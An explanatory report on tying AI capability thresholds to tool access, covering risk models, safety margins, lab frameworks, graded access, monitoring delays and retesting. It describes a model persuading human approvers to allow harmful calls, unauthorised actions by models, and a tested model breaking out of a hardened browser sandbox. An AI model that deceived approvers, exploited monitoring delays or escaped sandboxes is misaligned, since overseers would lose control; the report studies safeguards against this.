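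Readers could then see that a larger budget probably wouldn't have changed the result, and that an ordinary customer would be unlikely to do better with the same shell. They could also see that the test doesn't cover the same model with internet access, and that 50 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%. Anyone using the result to set a threshold would have to decide how much safety margin to add for these gaps.

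## Setting capability thresholds for access to tools

A capability threshold is a stated level of capability, measured by tests, above which a model gets stronger safeguards or loses access to a tool. If a developer sets it just above the capability of models that have caused no trouble so far, the threshold has no stated connection to any amount of harm.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose working backwards from the harm:

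1. Choose a *risk threshold*, which is a limit on how likely and how severe the harm may be.
2. Build a *risk model*, which traces the paths from what an AI model can do to that harm.
3. Find the capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. This is the capability threshold.

Other industries have long set limits on risk. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent continued safe flight at most once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers had no clear limits like these in 2024, according to Koessler and colleagues. The developers set capability thresholds mostly by asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that harm was.

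### A threshold for each set of tools

The earlier worked example can serve as a simple risk model. In it, the log-odds of success equal the model's capability *c* minus the task's difficulty *d*, and a tool lowers *d* from 4 to 1. Suppose that 1% of uses involve an attempt at the harm, and the operator decides that harm may follow in at most 0.1% of uses. Then

0.01 × probability of success ≤ 0.001

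so the success rate must stay at or below 10%. Solving the formula for capability gives

*c* = *d* + ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ *d* − 2.2

The threshold is therefore 1.8 without the tool and −1.2 with it. A model between these values is acceptable only without the tool. Of the three models in the example, the weak one (*c* = −2) may have the tool. The middle one (*c* = 2) and the strong one (*c* = 6) exceed the limit even without it, so withholding the tool does not make either acceptable.

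Each set of tools has its own capability threshold, so "below the threshold" is an incomplete description of a model unless the tools are specified.

The thresholds also depend on how often anyone attempts the harm. If the attempt rate is 2% instead of 1%, the success rate must stay at or below 5%, and both thresholds fall by about 0.7. If the attempt rate is 0.1% or lower, the calculation gives no threshold, because even a model that always succeeded would stay within the limit. An operator who relies on that result is trusting that users and the model will rarely attempt the harm, and a change of instructions can alter the model's propensities.

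A limit per use doesn't account for how often people use the model. Over a million uses, a limit of 0.1% allows 1,000 harms. Koessler and colleagues point out that a risk threshold needs a stated period, such as a flight-hour or a year. Suppose the operator instead tolerates one expected harm a year from 100,000 uses. With 1,000 attempts, the success rate can be at most 0.1%, so the capability thresholds drop to −2.9 without the tool and −5.9 with it.

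Setting a separate risk limit for each tool can accidentally loosen the overall limit. If an operator allows each of ten tools its own 0.1% risk of harm, the harms could add up to 1% of uses. Separate limits avoid this if they are strict enough. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast in a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total barely changed because the separate limits already added up to 90 in a million.

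### Total risk and added risk

For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit how much the AI increases the risk. If a similar limit allowed a tool to add at most 10 percentage points to the success rate, models with capability below about −1.1 could have the tool. Oddly, so could models above about 6.1, because they already succeed nearly 90% of the time without it.

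Operators therefore need both the total risk, to judge whether a model is acceptable in a given environment, and the marginal hazard, to judge whether withholding the tool would help.

The choice of baseline also causes problems between companies. If each developer counts only the harm it adds to what its competitors' models already make possible, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding which models need stronger safeguards, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

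### What a safety margin costs

Tests often understate what a model can do, for example because of a weak harness or a small budget. An operator can allow for this by subtracting a margin from the threshold. Without a margin, a model that tests at −1.2 but whose true capability is −0.2 would get the tool and succeed 23% of the time, causing more than twice the permitted harm.

The margin also keeps the tool from models that the tests measured correctly. To put a number on that cost, suppose the tool makes a useful job possible, with a difficulty of −2 on the same scale:

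| Margin | Highest measured capability allowed the tool | Success at the harmful task at that level | Failures in a row needed to show this | Useful jobs completed by the best permitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | 10% | 29 | 69% |
| 1 | −2.2 | 3.9% | 75 | 45% |
| 2 | −3.2 | 1.5% | 201 | 23% |
| 3 | −4.2 | 0.55% | 544 | 10% |

The last column assumes that the test was accurate, in which case the margin has drawbacks but no benefit. The fourth column gives the number of consecutive failures needed to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below the limit. A bigger margin therefore also requires more testing, unless the evaluator can estimate *c* from easier tasks.

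AISI's results with larger token budgets give a rough idea of how big the margin should be. The extra tokens made the time horizon of leading models on hacking tasks about seven times as long. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier example, that is a gain of about 1.7 units, which a margin of 1 would not have covered. The right margin may also differ between tool sets, since a model with a shell and a browser has more ways to use a larger budget than a model with neither.

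### Why the calculation should not settle the matter

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds should inform but not determine where developers set capability thresholds, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks from advanced AI reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about malicious actors and society's weak points.

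A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate of its risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. Another safeguard is to ask different assessors about different steps on the path to harm, so that no single person's judgement determines the overall estimate.

Setting a threshold also requires deciding how much harm to tolerate, which is a moral and political choice. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of existing limits in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. When the permitted success rate is low, changing the limit by that factor of 100,000 moves the capability threshold by about 11.5 units. The tool in the example moves it by 3, so the choice of limit could easily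 matter more than the tool.

Still, choosing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a finished model and an estimate of the risk, that this much risk was acceptable all along. It also shows when a developer is treating similar risks differently. A developer that sets thresholds by intuition might accept ten times as much expected harm from hacking as from biological misuse without anyone noticing.

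### What OpenAI's thresholds attach to

OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels in each of three areas. A model is *High* if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and *Critical* if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

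| Area and level | What the system can do | What the threshold attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Uplift for a type of user |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle when connected to tools and equipment | Uplift for a type of user, or a model with tools |
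| Cybersecurity, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | A model |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks given only a broad goal | A "tool-augmented model" in the first case, a model in the second |
| Self-improvement, High | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would | Uplift for a type of user |
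| Self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research | A model |

Tools affect whether a model reaches a capability threshold, even when the threshold doesn't mention them. OpenAI tests a version of each model that rarely refuses, using the best scaffolds available and the most capable settings. In effect, it rates the model with the strongest tools its evaluators can supply. It aims to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model, and it treats any single result as a lower bound.

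This gives one rating per model instead of one per tool set. In the worked example, it means applying the threshold of −1.2 to everyone. A model at *c* = 0 would count as too capable, although it succeeds only 1.8% of the time without the tool. The approach is simple and cautious, and the rating remains valid when a customer connects a tool that OpenAI has already allowed for.

A product's tools matter again when OpenAI chooses safeguards. The company can argue that the system's design and restricted permissions prevent a misaligned model from doing harm. A model rated High that cannot reach outside systems could therefore need fewer other protections than the same model with a browser.

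OpenAI says that its assessments account for uncertainty about elicitation, but its framework gives no numerical margin. The framework sets in advance the automated test scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. A group of company leaders then weighs all of the evidence and advises on what to do, so the company is judging its own product. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar use of numbers to inform a judgement.

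Under OpenAI's framework, new tools don't automatically trigger a new assessment. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. It also covers "significant new features" and other changes in deployment that make an existing report no longer reasonably applicable. Live internet access would presumably count as a significant new feature, but OpenAI has to decide that it does.

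### The EU's rules and the other companies' policies

The EU's Code of Practice addresses tools more directly, listing access to them as a source of systemic risk. It has developers define levels of risk in terms of model capabilities and lets them add other measures, so the threshold is mainly a property of the model. But the Code also lists access to additional tools among the changes that can require a developer to update its report on the model's risks, so a new tool can lead to a reassessment even if the model stays the same.

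Under the AI Act, whether these duties apply to a model depends partly on how much computation was used to train it. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Koessler and colleagues approve of such limits as a first filter, because developers can measure computation early and easily, but they consider it a very imperfect proxy for risk. Connecting a tool after training does not change the count. The Act allows for this to some extent, since the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on other criteria, including the tools the model can access.

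OpenAI has a separate document for the EU and California rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that, unlike the *Preparedness Framework*, it depends on legal compute thresholds.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also started from capabilities. The original 2023 version of Anthropic's policy tied specific model capabilities to specific safety measures. It required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective training computation, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tooling. Google DeepMind's first version, from 2024, included a biology threshold based on how much a model helps non-experts. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in computation and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these documents. Of the two original schedules,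 only Anthropic's explicitly covered tools, so its three-month check could catch a better tool even if nobody had reported it.

A more recent proposal would attach thresholds to the model alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Giving the model a shell does not change its perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. Decisions about tools would therefore have to depend almost entirely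 on the other evaluations.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which gave a model tools including a browser and a terminal. OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

That threshold concerns help for novices and doesn't mention tools, but tools could plausibly matter. OpenAI's framework describes biological tests that check both whether a system gives useful information and whether it can work directly with relevant tools, for instance by ordering materials over the internet. An agent with a browser may be able to place an order itself, rather than only describe how to do it as a chatbot would.

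The rating applied to the whole agent, so it doesn't show how much the browser or the terminal added to the risk. The framework's baseline can't show this either, because it compares people using the AI with people using the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI had no proof that the agent had reached the High threshold, but it could not confidently place the agent below it, so it applied the safeguards for models above the threshold. This worked as an informal safety margin.

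OpenAI at first handled GPT-6 Astra in a similar way, saying on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September after further tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

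The evidence included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying machine. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

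Tools therefore played a different part in this decision. The rating describes what Astra could do if someone supplied tools, so the model remains Critical even for a customer who gives it none. This is true under both wordings of the test. The 2025 framework refers to a "tool-augmented model" in one of its two tests for Critical. The September post omits that phrase when it restates the test, but its explanation of the rating includes tools and access.

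Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities at first. Other customers would get Astra with stricter limits on cyber work. OpenAI wanted companies to be able to use the model for defence without giving attackers the same abilities, and it also expects sales for defensive use to be an important source of revenue.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back certain larger runs for longer. It then concluded that its new safeguards were sufficient for release. The threshold changed what the company did, but OpenAI set it, tested the model against it and judged the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues propose using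 outside assessors to avoid this situation.

### Reviewing capability and access together

A rating for the model alone can't capture how its access changes over time. In November 2026, OpenAI described a system of reviews in which it considers, at successive stages, whether the protections are sufficient for what a model can do and what it can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages:

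- *Research.* OpenAI contains the model in isolated environments, without live internet access during training.
- *Internal deployment.* Staff start to use the model for their own work, and OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely.
- *External deployment.* Customers get the model, and the protections have to deal with both misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

The move from the first stage to the second shows why access needs its own review. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, in the second stage OpenAI's staff can let the model use more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The model may be no more capable than before, but it can now leak data or damage real systems. Isolation is no longer the main protection, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, monitoring and safeguards built into its systems.

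OpenAI had already written a rule that depends on both a model's capability and its access to tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of that model with tools. The rule doesn't cover weaker models with the same tools or Astra without tools.

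OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which is a good reason to reserve it for combinations of model and tool that need it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. A central system checks a job's authorisation each time the job requests output from a model, and refuses the request if staff or a monitor have stopped the job.

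A review by stage is less precise than a threshold for each tool set. OpenAI doesn't give a numerical limit on harm for moving a model from one stage to the next, so an outsider can't calculate which models should pass. But with a review by stage, someone has to reconsider the model when its access expands.

### Sharp thresholds and graded access

With a sharp threshold at −1.2, a model at −1.3 gets the tool and a model at −1.1 doesn't. Their success rates at the harmful task are 9% and 11%, a difference too small for most tests to detect. Graded access avoids this abrupt cutoff by adding conditions as capability rises.

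Other industries often set two limits on risk. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two limits, the operator has to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Below the lower limit, the operator can simply proceed. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI developers could similarly use several levels, each with its own safeguards.

For the tool in the worked example, suppose a person has to approve each risky call and stops 80% of harmful attempts. Only 0.2% of uses then involve an attempt that gets through, so the model may succeed at up to half of those without exceeding the limit. With this safeguard, the threshold rises from −1.2 to 1, and access could work as follows:

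- Up to −1.2, the model gets the tool without conditions.
- From −1.2 to 1, it gets the tool with approval for each risky call.
- From 1 to 1.8, it does not get the tool.
- Above 1.8, it needs further safeguards even without the tool.

Graded access also recovers much of the useful work lost to a safety margin. With a margin of 1, the best model allowed to use the tool under the sharp threshold completes 45% of the useful jobs. Requiring a person's approval raises the capability limit from −2.2 to 0, and the best permitted model then completes 88%, provided that the person never blocks useful work.

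The safeguard's success rate may fall as models become more capable, which would weaken this scheme. A strong model might describe a harmful call so convincingly that people approve it. If they stop only half of the attempts, the threshold with approval is about −0.4, and most of the middle tier disappears. An operator therefore has to test the safeguard with models as strong as those it will have to restrain. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk models out of their cyber safeguards, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves about one request in 12 for other safeguards to catch.

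Access can also depend on the user. If vetted security testers attempt harm in only 0.05% of uses, even a model that always succeeded would stay within the 0.1% limit. But this calculation covers only harm that people intend, and vetting users does not prevent attacks that the model starts by itself. OpenAI therefore treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to harm that need separate safeguards.

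Monitoring is a poor condition for access to tools that can cause harm quickly. Under rules it published in August, OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the monitoring system then raises its highest alert, staff have up to 30 more minutes to show that the alarm is false before they should pause the work. The system introduced in November can take up to 35 seconds to block further output after an order to stop. These delays may be acceptable for a network attack that takes many hours, but a payment or a database deletion needs to be checked before the tool call goes through.

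Sharp thresholds are easier for outsiders to verify and harder for a company to reinterpret when it wants to release a product. Graded access makes better use of tools, but every extra tier needs evidence that its safeguard works. A reasonable combination would be to deny the tool to every model above a sharp capability limit and grade access below it. Companies would still need fixed classes of tools for harms that a model can cause with one easy call.

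### When to test again

A threshold decision rests on estimates of the model's capability, the difficulty of the harmful task, the attempt rate and the severity of the harm. A change in any of them can make the decision wrong, so an operator should retest, or at least review the decision, after any of the following:

- *A new model.* This includes updates, fine-tuned versions and smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Both capability and propensity may have changed.
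- *A new or improved tool.* It may lower the difficulty of the harmful task, alone or in combination with tools that the model already has.
- *A new permission or connection.* Changing database access from read-only to full access adds no tool, but can turn a long attack into a single command.
- *A better elicitation method.* If a new harness or a larger budget raises scores, earlier tests understated the capability of models already in use.
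- *A change in users or instructions, or an incident.* Any of these may show that the attempt rate or the severity is higher than the operator assumed.

The operator or developer usually makes the first three changes, so a rule can require a review before they take effect. Better elicitation often comes from outside. A stranger may publish a harness that makes a two-year-old model much better at hacking, and the operator's own records won't show it. OpenAI says that it watches for new techniques and repeats its evaluations as needed. Setting a fixed date for the next review, as in Anthropic's original three-month schedule, helps anyone who might miss a new technique when it appears.

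Testing every small change in full would be impractical, but the fitted scales described earlier can help operators decide which changes matter. Suppose a model is 2 units below its threshold after allowing for the margin, and similar tools have lowered the difficulty of such tasks by at most 0.5 units. The operator could reasonably add the new tool after a brief check. If the model is only 0.3 units below, the operator needs to run a full comparison of the model with and without the tool.

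Small changes also add up. Five improvements that each lower the difficulty by 0.3 lower it by 1.5 in total, although each looks harmless on its own. The operator should therefore measure the total change since the last full test, not just the latest change, and should withhold the new access until the result is in.
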